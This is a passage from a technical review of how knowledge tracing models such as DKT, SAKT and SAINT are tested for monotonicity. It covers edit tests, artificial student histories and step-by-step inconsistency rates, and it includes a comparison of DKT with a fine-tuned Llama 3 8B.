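The most detailed published results are from 2021, when Kim and colleagues at the Korean education company Riiid tested DKT, SAKT and SAINT. They used two ASSISTments datasets, Statics2011, EdNet and the records of 182 middle-school students doing Spanish exercises. To study the effect of data size, they also drew samples of 5,000 and 100,000 students from EdNet. For each network on each dataset, they tried a range of settings, kept the version with the best validation AUC, and tested it on a separate set.

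Each history received one edit at the halfway point, which inserted an answer just before the middle one, deleted the middle one, or flipped it. A later prediction passed if it rose after an edit in the student's favour or fell after an edit against the student. Each cell below gives the pass rates in per cent for DKT, SAKT and SAINT, in that order.

| Dataset | AUC | Insertion | Deletion | Flip |
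|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.724 / 0.723 / 0.718 | 70.9 / 70.3 / 65.3 | 69.0 / 66.3 / 62.1 | 77.1 / 96.3 / 94.7 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 0.774 / 0.765 / 0.768 | 69.6 / 55.7 / 56.7 | 63.7 / 54.4 / 54.6 | 69.5 / 86.1 / 66.4 |
| Statics2011 | 0.827 / 0.825 / 0.828 | 71.1 / 61.0 / 58.2 | 60.7 / 55.9 / 49.2 | 93.4 / 92.9 / 84.7 |
| Spanish | 0.834 / 0.846 / 0.836 | 80.1 / 75.6 / 60.7 | 81.6 / 81.9 / 59.7 | 87.5 / 89.1 / 83.9 |
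| EdNet, 5,000 students | 0.733 / 0.738 / 0.733 | 66.3 / 78.0 / 75.9 | 65.6 / 75.3 / 71.9 | 75.2 / 95.0 / 95.8 |
| EdNet, 100,000 students | 0.772 / 0.776 / 0.772 | 83.2 / 80.6 / 77.3 | 80.3 / 76.8 / 73.5 | 87.8 / 94.8 / 95.5 |
| EdNet, 605,763 students | 0.781 / 0.791 / 0.786 | 72.7 / 71.6 / 71.2 | 72.3 / 68.3 / 69.5 | 79.5 / 83.6 / 86.0 |
| Average | 0.778 / 0.780 / 0.777 | 73.4 / 70.4 / 66.5 | 70.4 / 68.4 / 62.9 | 81.4 / 91.1 / 86.7 |

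SAINT's 49.2% for deletions on Statics is the lowest figure in the table and no better than chance, yet SAINT had the highest AUC on that dataset. The three networks' AUCs are within 0.01 of each other on every dataset except Spanish, where the gap is 0.012. The network with the best AUC also had the best insertion pass rate on three of the seven datasets, about as many as would be expected from picking a network at random.

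On average, DKT did better than SAKT and SAINT on insertions and deletions but worse on flips. Models generally do better on flips partly because a flip combines a deletion with an insertion, so its effect should be larger and less likely to be hidden by noise. Kim and colleagues found that flips moved predictions about twice as far. A rough calculation suggests that this larger effect explains DKT's result but not the others. If the changes after an edit follow a bell curve, insertions and deletions have equal spread, and their errors are independent, the average insertion and deletion rates imply flip pass rates of about 79% for DKT, 76% for SAKT and 70% for SAINT. DKT's actual rate was close, at 81%, but SAKT reached 91% and SAINT 87%.

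In the two attention networks, SAKT and SAINT, the errors from deleting and inserting must therefore largely cancel when the two edits happen together. This may be because insertions and deletions shift the position of every later answer, while flips do not. SAKT and SAINT attach a code to each position, and DKT has no such code. If this explanation is right, many of the attention networks' insertion and deletion failures are due more to the shift in position than to how they process right and wrong answers.

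Training on more students did not always raise the pass rates. DKT's insertion pass rate on EdNet rose from 66.3% with 5,000 students to 83.2% with 100,000, then fell to 72.7% with the full dataset. From 100,000 students to the full dataset, AUC improved for all three networks, but all nine pass rates fell. Each cell in the table comes from a single trained model, and a different random initialization might have given different rates, but a drop in all nine is probably not due to chance alone.

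More data might have taught the networks real exceptions to monotonicity, but longer histories in the full dataset could also explain the result. By Kim and colleagues' counts, students average 104 and 110 answers in the two samples and 228 in the full dataset, a gap too wide for random sampling to produce. The comparison therefore varies the length of histories as well as the number of students. Longer histories add many predictions far from the edit, where the effect is small and its sign is close to random.

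### How far the predictions moved

The average effect of an insertion was at most about two percentage points, and it generally shrank as the student answered more questions. On ASSISTments 2017 and Statics, the average effect for SAKT and SAINT fluctuated around zero, so these networks showed no consistent response to the inserted answer. That fits their insertion pass rates of 56% to 61%.

Individual predictions could move much further, with an inserted answer still shifting a prediction by as much as 80 points after 40 more answers. Kim and colleagues do not report how many predictions moved this far, or how many of those moved in the wrong direction. An 80-point rise after one correct answer would pass the monotonicity test, but the researchers treat such jumps as failures of robustness, a separate property that limits how much one answer should matter. They add that a large effect may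 be justified if the two questions test similar concepts.

On the full EdNet data, SAKT and SAINT showed larger single effects than DKT, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the attention networks' better accuracy. Their AUC is less than 0.01 higher than DKT's, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

They also tested whether the networks respond strongly enough to overwhelming evidence. In this convergence test, an artificial student answers the same question 50 times, always correctly or always incorrectly. The researchers created one student of each kind for every question and measured how well the predictions separated the two groups. They also measured how fast the average prediction over a set of questions changes from answer to answer, and checked whether predictions for a new student reflect how hard each question is. The results below are averages over the seven datasets.

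| Measure | DKT | SAKT | SAINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence AUC, 5th attempt | 0.749 | 0.827 | 0.786 |
| Convergence AUC, 10th attempt | 0.817 | 0.918 | 0.888 |
| Convergence AUC, 50th attempt | 0.876 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Mean change in average prediction per answer (points) | 4.10 | 1.81 | 3.44 |
| Correlation of initial predictions with success rates | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

DKT, the best network on insertions, was the worst on convergence. On ASSISTments 2017 its convergence AUC was 0.695 at the 50th attempt. For students who always failed, its average prediction settled above 0.5, so it predicted that the typical one would succeed after 49 failures. For students who always succeeded, its average prediction levelled off at around 0.7 on three of the datasets. The predictions of SAKT and SAINT came closer to 0 and 1 but fluctuated more on the way. With more data, DKT's AUC at the 50th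 attempt rose from 0.744 on the smallest version of EdNet to 0.990 on the largest.

On most datasets, even the better networks predicted a chance of about 0.3 that a student who had always failed would answer correctly. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the teaching material that comes with each question. That explanation seems doubtful for a student who has just failed the same question 49 times. Real records probably contain hardly any such students, so the networks would have little data from which to learn the right value.

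The convergence results make it harder to rank models by pass rate. DKT's predictions usually moved in the right direction but by too little, and a network can score well on an edit test even when its predictions change too little to help a student.

### Why a pass rate is hard to interpret

A network whose predictions moved at random would pass about half the time, so SAKT's average of 70.4% on insertions is closer to chance than to a perfect score. The baseline for deletions may not be 50%, because the tester deletes whatever answer the student gave at the midpoint, and 77% of all answers in the Statics data are correct. If the midpoint is typical, a network that lowered its predictions after every deletion, regardless of the answer, would pass about 77% of the time, and one that always raised them would pass about 23% of the time.

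This problem arises because the published rates pool edits to right and wrong answers. A network might raise its predictions after any insertion because the student has had more practice. It would then pass every test with an inserted right answer and fail every test with an inserted wrong one. On an even mix it would score 50%, the same as a network that reacted at random. Pooling also makes the datasets hard to compare. In ASSISTments 2017, only 37% of answers are right, so most deletions probably remove a mistake, and even an accurate prediction can fall after such an edit.

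The pass rate counts a drop of 0.0001 as heavily as a drop of 0.2. Most of the tiny changes occur far from the edit, so long histories pull the rate towards 50%. Suppose that the first 20 predictions after an edit go the right way 90% of the time, and all later ones go the right way half the time. A student with 20 predictions after the edit then has a pass rate of 90%, and a student with 200 has a pass rate of 54%, even though the network behaves the same way for both. Length does not explain all the low rates, since the Spanish histories are the longest and DKT passed 80% of the insertion checks on them.

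Editing an answer on one skill also affects predictions for other skills, where a prediction that violates monotonicity is more likely to be accurate. Kim and colleagues assume such exceptions are rare in a tutor that covers one subject. But they report violation rates for all skills combined, so readers can't tell how many of the violations are on the edited skill.

A model can pass an edit test on an unrelated skill because of a fault. In *Practical Evaluation of Deep Knowledge Tracing Models for use in Learning Platforms*, Yamkovenko, Hogg and colleagues (2025) gave SAKT an artificial student who had answered every question on ratios correctly and then began to fail questions on negative numbers. The predictions for ratios fell. This would pass an edit test, because a wrong answer should not raise a later prediction. But the researchers call it unwanted and attribute it to the network's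 reliance on whether recent answers were right or wrong, whatever their subject. A network that tracked only recent success could therefore score very well on monotonicity.

Kim and colleagues edited each history at its midpoint because they wanted a typical result. They did not search for the edit most likely to cause a violation in each student's history, so even with a pass rate of 100%, a different edit to the same history could cause one.

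### Tests since 2021

The pass rates above are for three designs published between 2015 and 2020. Researchers now use newer networks for knowledge tracing, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full edit test on them, so these pass rates are poor evidence about current models.

The closest thing to a replication is another experiment by Yamkovenko and colleagues at the online learning platform Khan Academy. They trained an LSTM network and SAKT on 114 million answers from about 564,000 students in a sixth-grade mathematics course. For students who had at least 250 answers and were not in the training data, they flipped the answer just before each prediction and measured how far the prediction moved. Flips early in a history had the largest effects, and after about 50 answers the median change settled at roughly 0.06 to 0.1.

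These changes are larger than the two-point average in Kim and colleagues' 2021 study, but the two figures measure different things. Yamkovenko and colleagues flipped the most recent answer, looked only at the next prediction, and ignored the sign of the change. Kim and colleagues' average comes from insertions, includes predictions long after the edit, and lets rises and falls offset each other. The newer experiment tested how well the networks tolerate a careless click, so Yamkovenko and colleagues had no particular need to record whether predictions rose or fell. They therefore give no violation rate, although the same runs could have produced one with almost no extra work.

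Such checks are rare in general. *A Systematic Review of Deep Knowledge Tracing (2015-2025)* (2025) covers 84 studies, of which 90.5% relied mainly on AUC. Only three (3.6%) quantified whether predictions develop consistently as a student's history grows, even though doing so requires no edited histories.

### Whether an edited history still describes a student

An edit test assumes that the edited record still describes the same student, with slightly better or worse evidence. In *Interpretable Knowledge Tracing via Response Influence-based Counterfactual Reasoning*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2023) flip past answers to explain a network's predictions, but they doubted this assumption. They warn that changing one answer could have unpredictable effects on later answers and make earlier ones unreliable. For example, if a student really had failed Tuesday's question, they might have failed Wednesday's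 too.

Their remedy is to use monotonicity to choose which answers still look trustworthy after the flip, and to keep only those. If a right answer becomes wrong, the record describes a weaker student, who would presumably still have made the other mistakes but might not have got the other questions right. Filtering answers this way is sensible for an explanation, but it would be circular in a test of monotonicity, because it builds the expected result into the edited history.

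The objection matters less if we read the test as a question about evidence. Monotonicity then concerns which of two possible records, identical except for one answer, should lead to the higher prediction. It does not concern what would have happened to the student if that answer had been different, so on this reading it is right to leave the later answers unchanged.

An edited record may describe a history that could not occur. For example, a tutor might end practice on a skill after three correct answers in a row. If a student's record reads right, right, wrong, right, and the tester flips the wrong answer, the edited record shows four correct answers in a row, but the tutor would have stopped after the third. The training data contains no such records, so the network's prediction depends on how it extrapolates. A monotonicity violation on such a record is still a defect in the learned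 function, but it may never occur when the tutor is in use.

In *Positive or Negative?*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar internal summaries to two histories labelled as equivalent and different summaries to two labelled as distinct. Researchers usually make such pairs by altering a real history, assuming that the alteration either preserves or distorts the student's knowledge. This team tried each alteration under both labels, using the answers of 3,695 students in the 2009 ASSISTments data, and compared the resulting AUCs.

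Random alterations worked better when labelled as equivalent to the original history than when labelled as different. The difference in AUC was 0.015 for replacing part of a history, 0.003 for shuffling its order and 0.002 for cropping it. Adding plausible answers at the beginning or end, which resembles an insertion edit, worked about equally well with either label. Another alteration, the branching path, keeps the start of a history, generates a plausible new continuation, and finishes on the same skill as the original but with the last answer flipped. Ahn and colleagues designed it to represent a student with different knowledge, but it unexpectedly reached a higher AUC when they labelled it as equivalent (0.733) than when they labelled it as different (0.719).

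If a higher AUC means that the label was right, a new continuation with a flipped ending leaves the student's knowledge much the same. Ahn and colleagues call AUC indirect evidence and conclude that the alterations people judge to preserve knowledge may not be the ones that do so for a network. The branching path also changes many answers at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of a flip or show that flips are meaningless, and it comes from a single dataset. The study does give testers a reason to prefer small edits, since the more of a history they rewrite, the less sure they can be about what the new version implies about the student. Of the single edits, a flip is the most conservative because it keeps every question in place.

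### What a better test would report

A more informative test would report results separately for edits to right answers and edits to wrong ones, and for predictions about the same question, the same skill and other skills. For each combination, it would give the average and largest wrong-way changes, and the share of predictions that move the wrong way by more than a stated amount, such as 0.01 or 0.05. That amount should depend on how the prediction is used. If a tutor moves students on at 0.80, a drop of 0.002 will affect almost nobody, but a drop of 0.05 could hold back everyone just above 0.80. The test should also cover several training runs of the same network, so that readers can tell differences between architectures from those caused by random initialization.

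The acceptable violation rate varies by case. If a course's software uses recorded answers to pick questions, the rate above the threshold should be close to zero for flips on the same question. It can be slightly higher for insertions and deletions on the same skill, to allow for forgetting and lost lessons. For other skills the rate is still worth reporting, but a target of zero would penalise networks that have learned real relationships between skills.

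Average rates should come with a search for the worst case. For single edits, the tester can try everything. A history of 100 answers in a course with 100 skills allows 100 flips, 100 deletions and 20,200 insertions, few enough to run on a small network. If the model distinguishes individual questions instead of skills, EdNet's 13,528 questions allow about 2.7 million insertions for a history of the same length. Combining two or more edits soon makes it impossible to try everything, and the tester then needs a method that searches where violations are likely.

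Work on simpler models suggests that such a search is worthwhile. In *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) tested 90 models that make predictions from tables of data, such as an applicant's income and working hours. Their method trains a decision tree to imitate the model, then uses a logic solver to find a pair of inputs for which the tree violates monotonicity. It then tests that pair on the real model. If the real model does not violate monotonicity on the pair, the method adds the result to the tree's training data and searches again.

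This directed search found violations in 68 of the 90 models. Random testing that spread its test cases widely found them in 58, and a standard tool for generating random tests found them in 42. Ten of the models came from an algorithm with built-in monotonicity constraints. Two of those ten still had violations, which only the directed search found. Both random methods had a budget of 1,000 tests. Even when 1,000 independent random tests reveal no violation, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, and at that rate a tutor that makes millions of predictions would often produce violations. The directed search missed violations in nine models that the random methods caught. All nine were inaccurate models that the tree apparently imitated badly, so a careful tester would use both approaches.

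A similar search is feasible for student histories. *KTCF* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) looks for sets of wrong answers that a student would have had to get right for DKT to predict success on a particular question. The method starts from the real record and uses the network's gradients to choose which answers to change. It can change only wrong answers, with a penalty for each change and for changes to distant skills. On 200 histories from a large mathematics dataset, the best version found a successful set 93% of the time. It took about three seconds per history and changed about 50 of the 200 answers in each.

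They wanted to give students advice and did not report a violation rate. But reversing the goal would turn the method into a monotonicity test. The search would still change only wrong answers to right ones, but it would look for the set of changes that lowers the prediction most. No set of these changes can lower a monotone model's prediction, so any drop that remains when the tester reruns the network on the full edited history is a violation. The tester could then sort the violations by how closely the edited histories resemble real ones, and start with those the tutor is likely to encounter.

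## Tests on artificial students

A drop in the predicted chance of success after an edit to a real record may be justified, because the record usually mixes several skills and the tester seldom knows why the student was given those questions. Researchers can avoid most of this uncertainty by inventing the whole history. Suppose one artificial student answers 20 questions on a single skill and gets them all right, while another gets 20 wrong on the same skill. A model should give the first student a better chance of answering the next question on that skill correctly.

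This holds even if students learn much more from mistakes. In the earlier example of a tutor that explains every mistake, one wrong answer left a weak student with a slightly higher mastery estimate than one right answer. But after 20 answers at the same rates, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing predicts 0.90 for the student who was always right and 0.68 for the one who was always wrong, because each mistake is further evidence that the lessons have not worked.

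Ding and Larson (2021), in *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing*, ran DKT on an "oracle student" who gives 100 correct answers in a row on one skill. In their plots for three skills, the network's internal state started in a different place for each skill, but it changed little after about 20 answers and ended up in nearly the same place for all three. After 20 correct answers on one skill, most predictions for other skills were also above 0.5. A network can therefore give the oracle student a high prediction simply because it responds to correct answers on any skill.

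### Twenty-one histories for each skill

In *Prior Knowledge on the Dynamics of Skill Acquisition Improves Deep Knowledge Tracing*, Pan and Tezuka (2021) developed a finer test from the oracle student. They had noticed that DKT often gave lower predictions for students on a run of correct answers than for students on a run of mistakes, which they named the inverted prediction problem. To measure it, they built 21 histories of 20 answers for each skill q. The history sₖ consists of 20 − k wrong answers followed by k right ones, so s₀ is all wrong, s₂₀ is all right, and s₅ has 15 wrong answers followed by five right ones. Changing the last wrong answer to a right one turns each history before s₂₀ into the next, so the ordering by favourable edits ranks all 21.

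The researchers trained DKT on real answers, ran it on each artificial history and recorded ŷ(sₖ, q), the predicted chance of success on another question on skill q. For one skill in the 2009 ASSISTments data, the prediction rose almost steadily with k. For another it fell almost steadily, so the prediction was lower when the student had been succeeding for longer. On a third skill, DKT predicted a higher chance of success for the student who got every answer right than for the one who got every answer wrong, but its predictions fell over part of the range in between.

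Pan and Tezuka summarise these curves with two measures. The measure r₁ is the share of the Q skills on which the all-right student scores higher than the all-wrong one:

r₁ = (1/Q) Σ_q 1[ŷ(s₂₀, q) > ŷ(s₀, q)],

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. This ignores the 19 histories in between. The measure r₂ includes them by using normalized discounted cumulative gain, a common score for ranked search results. To calculate it, sort the 21 histories from the highest prediction to the lowest, and let kᵢ be the number of right answers in the history at rank i. The sum Σ kᵢ / log₂(i + 1) gives the top ranks the most weight. Dividing this sum by its largest possible value gives 1 for a perfect order, and r₂ is the average over all skills.

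On this definition, a completely reversed order gets the lowest score, 0.62, and a random order scores 0.81 on average. An r₂ of 0.8 is therefore no better than chance.

DKT ordered the extremes correctly for 91 of 110 skills on ASSISTments 2009 and 99 of 100 on ASSISTments 2015, with r₂ values of 0.886 and 0.924, respectively. On Statics2011 it did so for only 639 of 1,223 skills (52%), about the rate expected by chance, and its r₂ of 0.779 was below the random average. AUC did not reflect this failure, since it was higher on Statics2011 (0.787) than on ASSISTments 2015 (0.703), where DKT inverted only one skill.

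### Labels that never repeat

The Statics result probably has more to do with the dataset's labels than with how DKT responds to answers. Pan and Tezuka treat the 1,223 labels as skills, but the survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022) counts only 85 skills in the course. It explains that researchers usually create the labels by joining a problem's name to the name of a step within it, and that they keep only first attempts. Each label should therefore appear at most once in a student's history. *Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021) reports figures consistent with this, as its longest Statics history has 1,181 answers, fewer than the number of labels.

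DKT therefore had no examples of repeated labels to learn from. Its training loss covers only the questions that students meet next, so it never included a prediction for a label the student had already answered. The test uses only those predictions, and their values are a by-product of fitting other predictions, so a score near 50% is unsurprising.

DKT scored about the same on Simulated-5, a set of virtual students that Piech and colleagues created for their original paper. According to *How deep is knowledge tracing?* (2016), these students all do the same 50 exercises in the same order, and the labels identify the exercises rather than the five skills behind them. So no label repeats here either, and DKT ordered the extremes correctly for only 26 of the 50 exercises. The lack of repeated labels is enough to explain this score, though Pan and Tezuka suggest that the simulation may not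 reproduce how real students' success carries forward to later exercises.

In the ASSISTments data the labels repeat, but long runs on one skill are scarce. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2026) explains that students in the 2009 data moved on to another problem set, usually on a different skill, after three correct answers in a row. Seventeen of the 21 artificial histories contain a longer run than that. The paper also reports that, in earlier work, the number of students still practising a skill fell to a half or a third over the first eight attempts.

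DKT therefore had to extrapolate on the ASSISTments datasets too, and it mostly did so in the right direction. This makes the 19 inverted skills on ASSISTments 2009 harder to attribute to extrapolation than the 584 on Statics, although some of the 19 may have had little data. Both r₁ and r₂ fell when Pan and Tezuka made the artificial histories longer, as we would expect if the network does worse on histories further from its training data.

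Failures on such unusual histories can still matter in practice. A tutor that replaced the three-in-a-row rule with a threshold on DKT's predictions might keep a student practising long after the third correct answer, producing the runs on which the network is least reliable. Newer data would allow a fairer test. Zhang and colleagues used records from 2019 to 2024 that include problem sets without the three-in-a-row rule. Students with at least eight attempts at one of the four most practised skills averaged 26 problems per skill. Runs of 20 correct answers should be fairly common among strong students in these records, since someone who gets 90% of questions right has a 12% chance of getting any given 20 in a row. Runs of 20 mistakes would still be rare.

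### Pre-training on invented histories

To correct the inversions, Pan and Tezuka train DKT on the artificial histories before training it on real data. They compare this to a Bayesian prior, which often works like a few invented observations. If an event happened in three of four tries, adding one invented success and one invented failure changes its estimated probability from 0.75 to 0.67. The comparison is loose because the invented observations stay in the estimate, whereas training on real data can overwrite what a network learned in pre-training.

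Each cell below gives results for 0, 10 and 150 rounds of pre-training, in that order.

| Dataset | Labels | Extremes in the right order | r₂ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 110 | 91 / 105 / 106 | 0.886 / 0.916 / 0.897 | 0.802 / 0.803 / 0.805 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 100 | 99 / 99 / 95 | 0.924 / 0.921 / 0.928 | 0.703 / 0.703 / 0.705 |
| Simulated-5 | 50 | 26 / 44 / 46 | 0.792 / 0.895 / 0.891 | 0.777 / 0.777 / 0.773 |
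| Statics2011 | 1,223 | 639 / 934 / 716 | 0.779 / 0.886 / 0.810 | 0.787 / 0.794 / 0.792 |

Ten rounds of pre-training helped most where DKT had been at chance. On Statics, the number of correctly ordered labels rose to 934, but after 150 rounds it was only 716, and r₂ was back at the level of a random order. Even in the best case, 289 Statics labels remained inverted, so Pan and Tezuka's claim that pre-training solves the inverted prediction problem is too strong. On ASSISTments 2015, which had almost nothing to correct, 150 rounds raised the number of inverted skills from one to five.

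AUC changed very little, rising by at most 0.007 on the three real datasets and falling by 0.004 on the simulated one. The largest gain on ASSISTments 2009, 0.003, is only slightly more than the variation between the five cross-validation folds. But pre-training gave the network a higher AUC at the start of training on real data. Pan and Tezuka infer that ordinary DKT may spend its first few passes through the data learning that success predicts later success.

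Pan and Tezuka measured the improvement in r₁ and r₂ on the same 21 histories per skill that they used for pre-training. The improvement shows that the network kept some of what it had learned from those histories after training on real data, but not that it would make fewer mistakes when a tester inserts a correct answer into a real student's record.

In the artificial histories, only right answers follow a right answer, as intended, but each wrong answer also makes a right answer more likely to come next. After one wrong answer, 20 of the 21 histories are still possible, and the next answer is right in only one of them, so the chance of success is 1 in 20. After 19 wrong answers, two histories remain, and the chance is 1 in 2. A network that fitted these histories perfectly would raise its prediction with each additional mistake, which is a monotonicity violation. More rounds of pre-training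 give the network more opportunity to learn this pattern, which might partly explain why 150 rounds did worse than 10 on Statics, but this is only a guess. Pan and Tezuka attribute the lower AUC after 150 rounds to a prior that is too strong.

They also consider that the method takes little computation, because a dataset has far fewer skills than answers. On ASSISTments 2009, one round of pre-training uses 46,200 invented answers, compared with 328,291 real ones. But on Statics, which has 1,223 labels, a round uses 513,660 invented answers, nearly three times the number of real ones.

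### The same answers in a different order

Artificial histories that mix skills can also test whether a model depends on the order of the answers. Yamkovenko and colleagues tested the networks they had trained on about 564,000 Khan Academy students. They invented two students who answer the same seven ratio questions correctly and the same seven negative-number questions incorrectly. One student does the ratios first, and the other does them last. At the end, SAKT's average prediction for ratio questions differed by more than 0.10 between the two students. The LSTM network behaved similarly. When the researchers repeated the test on all pairings of 38 exercises from three units, the final predictions differed by 0.28 on average.

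This gap isn't a monotonicity violation, because both students have seven right answers and seven wrong ones, and the ordering doesn't rank their histories. A model could respect the whole ordering and still have the largest possible gap. One example is a model that predicts the share of right answers among the last seven, regardless of which skill they test. Inserting a right answer, deleting a wrong one or flipping a wrong one to right never lowers that share, yet the model predicts 0 for the student who did the ratios first and 1 for the student who did them last. The order test therefore measures how much a network depends on order and on recent streaks.

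Some dependence on order is reasonable, because a student who practised ratios first has had more time to forget them. But the delay is only seven questions, and a gap of 0.28 is large for forgetting over so short a time. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing in its usual form would predict no gap, since it tracks each skill separately. Yamkovenko and colleagues themselves doubt that the gap reflects real student behaviour.

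The histories in this test are also more realistic than runs of 20 answers on a single skill. The students in the training data averaged 203 answers on 22 skills, or about nine per skill, so seven in a row on one skill is not unusual. However, Yamkovenko and colleagues trained only on students who had answered at least 75% of their questions in the order of the course. One artificial student in each pair presumably works against that order, so the network may have had less relevant data for that student.

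Ding and Larson had found a related effect in real records. They rearranged each history so that skills alternated more, while keeping the order of answers within each skill. DKT's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.72 on one ASSISTments 2009 dataset, but only from 0.70 to 0.68 on EdNet. They suggested that attention might help a network keep track of skills practised long ago, but SAKT uses attention and still had the gap of 0.28.

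That gap is also larger than the effect of flipping a student's most recent answer, which has a median of about 0.06 to 0.1 after about 50 answers. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the artificial students had only 14 answers each, and flipping an answer also has a larger effect that early in a sequence.

### Advice for learning platforms

Yamkovenko and colleagues conclude, partly from the networks' accuracy, that such networks are usable in some products and unsuitable for others. Both networks had an AUC of 0.81 on students held back from training, but both gave a prediction above 0.5 for slightly more than half of the questions that students got wrong. Isolated mistakes were the hardest to predict, and the researchers think many may be momentary slips that no model could predict. They think platforms shouldn't use these models for high-stakes decisions about who has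 failed to understand a topic.

They also advise platforms to ignore the predictions for new students. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 10 to 20 answers and then levelled off, but they recommend waiting longer because of the flip results. In the meantime, a platform could give everyone the same opening questions or use an adaptive test based on item response theory.

The researchers describe two possible uses of the model. In the first, students work through a course in a fixed order and must answer a minimum number of questions on each skill, and the model is used only to decide whether they need more practice before moving on. The researchers see no critical problem with this use, because no student can skip a skill entirely. In the second, students practise skills in any order, and the model's predictions for every skill are used to show what each student knows. A few mistakes on a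 new topic would then lower the estimates for skills the student has always got right, and a teacher might step in, or the student might go back to practise those skills, unnecessarily.

The fixed-order course sets a minimum number of questions, which protects students whose predictions are too high but not those who have to keep practising because a violation lowered their prediction. A platform could limit this extra practice by also setting a maximum number of questions per skill, or by letting students move on after several correct answers in a row, whatever the model predicts.

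### Simulated students with known abilities

A tester can give an artificial student a set of abilities and let chance determine each answer, instead of writing out the answers by hand. Cook, Zerouali and colleagues tested their knowledge tracing model this way in *UNVaMP*. They simulated 10,000 students at a time, each with 250 answers and fixed abilities in five correlated skills, and varied the amount of noise in the answers. This let them compare the model's estimates with the students' true abilities, which is impossible with real students.

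The same method could settle some doubtful cases in edit tests. If a correct answer lowers a network's prediction in a real course, the drop may be accurate, for example because success on one skill explains away an earlier success. In a simulation, the tester knows the rules that produced the answers and can calculate, or closely approximate, the best possible prediction for both the original and the edited history. If the best prediction doesn't fall, a drop in the network's prediction is a mistake. The simulation could include the tutor's rules for choosing questions and ending practice, to keep the simulated histories close to real ones.

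The results of these tests depend on how well the simulated students resemble real ones. Some researchers now use language models to play the students, and *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) formally requires these students to be monotonic, meaning that a student who has mastered every skill at least as well as another must have at least as high an expected score on every question. This condition compares what two students know, whereas the monotonicity condition on a knowledge tracing model compares their records. Testing a knowledge tracing model for monotonicity requires simulated students who meet the condition on mastery. If better-prepared students did worse on some questions, a right answer to one of those questions would be evidence of weaker preparation, and an accurate model would lower its prediction.

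## Following predictions as real students answer

Tests that use edited records or artificial students give a model histories that no real student produced. A step comparison instead follows the model's estimate for a skill from one attempt to the next by a real student. It shows what a tutor using the model would have seen, but the researcher can't control what happens between two estimates.

### Volatility and the inconsistency rate

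Hooshyar and colleagues describe a model's behaviour with two numbers. Let P₁, …, P_T be its estimates for one skill at a student's consecutive attempts. Volatility is the average size of the changes:

V = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ |Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁|, for t from 2 to T.

The inconsistency rate is the share of those changes that go the wrong way. If Pₜ is the prediction made just before attempt t, we can write it as

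I = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ 1[sign(Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁) ≠ 2rₜ₋₁ − 1],

where rₜ₋₁ is the previous answer, so that 2rₜ₋₁ − 1 is +1 after a right answer and −1 after a wrong one. The two measures match the two problems that Yeung and Yeung had found in DKT, whose predictions sometimes moved against the student's answer and were also wavy over time.

In an invented example, a student attempts a skill six times and answers right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. This gives five steps.

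| Step | Prediction | Change | Answer just given | Answer being predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 → 0.58 | +0.08 | right | right |
| 2 | 0.58 → 0.55 | −0.03 | right (mismatch) | wrong |
| 3 | 0.55 → 0.49 | −0.06 | wrong | right (mismatch) |
| 4 | 0.49 → 0.56 | +0.07 | right | wrong (mismatch) |
| 5 | 0.56 → 0.60 | +0.04 | wrong (mismatch) | wrong (mismatch) |

The five changes add up to 0.28, so volatility is 0.056. Two of them contradict the answer just given, so the inconsistency rate is 0.4. If we instead compare each change with the answer being predicted, three are mismatches and the rate is 0.6.

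Published descriptions leave some doubt about which answer researchers compare with each change in prediction. Hooshyar and colleagues describe updates that contradict the student's observed response, and their example, a fall after a correct answer, suggests they mean the answer just given. *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which uses the same rate to compare DKT with a rule-based variant, defines the expected direction by the "subsequent response". But its example, a rise after an incorrect answer, also suggests the answer just given. Neither paper gives a formula that shows which answer to use.

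Only comparing a change in prediction with the answer just given tests how a model reacts to evidence; comparing it with the next answer tests whether the model can anticipate that answer. If a student alternates between right and wrong answers, a model whose prediction rises after every right answer and falls after every wrong one scores a perfect 0 on the first comparison and the worst possible score, 1, on the second. The examples in both papers suggest that their results more likely use the first comparison.

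### DKT against a language model

Hooshyar and colleagues used the rate to ask whether a general-purpose language model could replace a specialised one. They used ASSISTments data from 2009–2010 and kept only questions with a single skill tag. They trained on 5,784 students and tested on 724 others, who gave 43,470 answers. Their DKT model was a small recurrent network that received only the skill and the result of each past answer.

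The language model was Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Its prompt listed the number, skill name and result of each of the student's past quizzes, then the number and skill of the next quiz, but did not include the text of any question. The prompt asked for a 1 if the student would be right and a 0 otherwise, and the researchers calculated a probability from the scores the model gave to those two characters. They tested the model as released and again after fine-tuning it on the training students. Fine-tuning took 198 hours on two high-end processors, while DKT trained in 51 seconds on a much cheaper one.

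| Model | AUC | Volatility | Inconsistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.83 | 0.108 | 0.406 |
| Llama 3 8B, untuned | 0.69 | 0.116 | 0.501 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.295 | 0.453 |

The changes in the untuned model's predictions agreed in direction with the students' answers no more often than chance. Its AUC of 0.69 was still well above chance, perhaps because the skills' names indicate which ones are hard, regardless of the student's record. Fine-tuning improved both the AUC and the agreement in direction, but it also more than doubled the average change between attempts.

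About four in ten of DKT's updates went the wrong way, so the researchers are too generous in describing them as stable and directionally correct. DKT was the most consistent of the three models, but it beat the fine-tuned language model by less than five percentage points.

The fine-tuned model also seemed to perform poorly on long records. Among students with few switches between right and wrong answers, its error rate rose from 18% in the middle of their records to 25% at the end, while DKT's fell from 15% to 12%.

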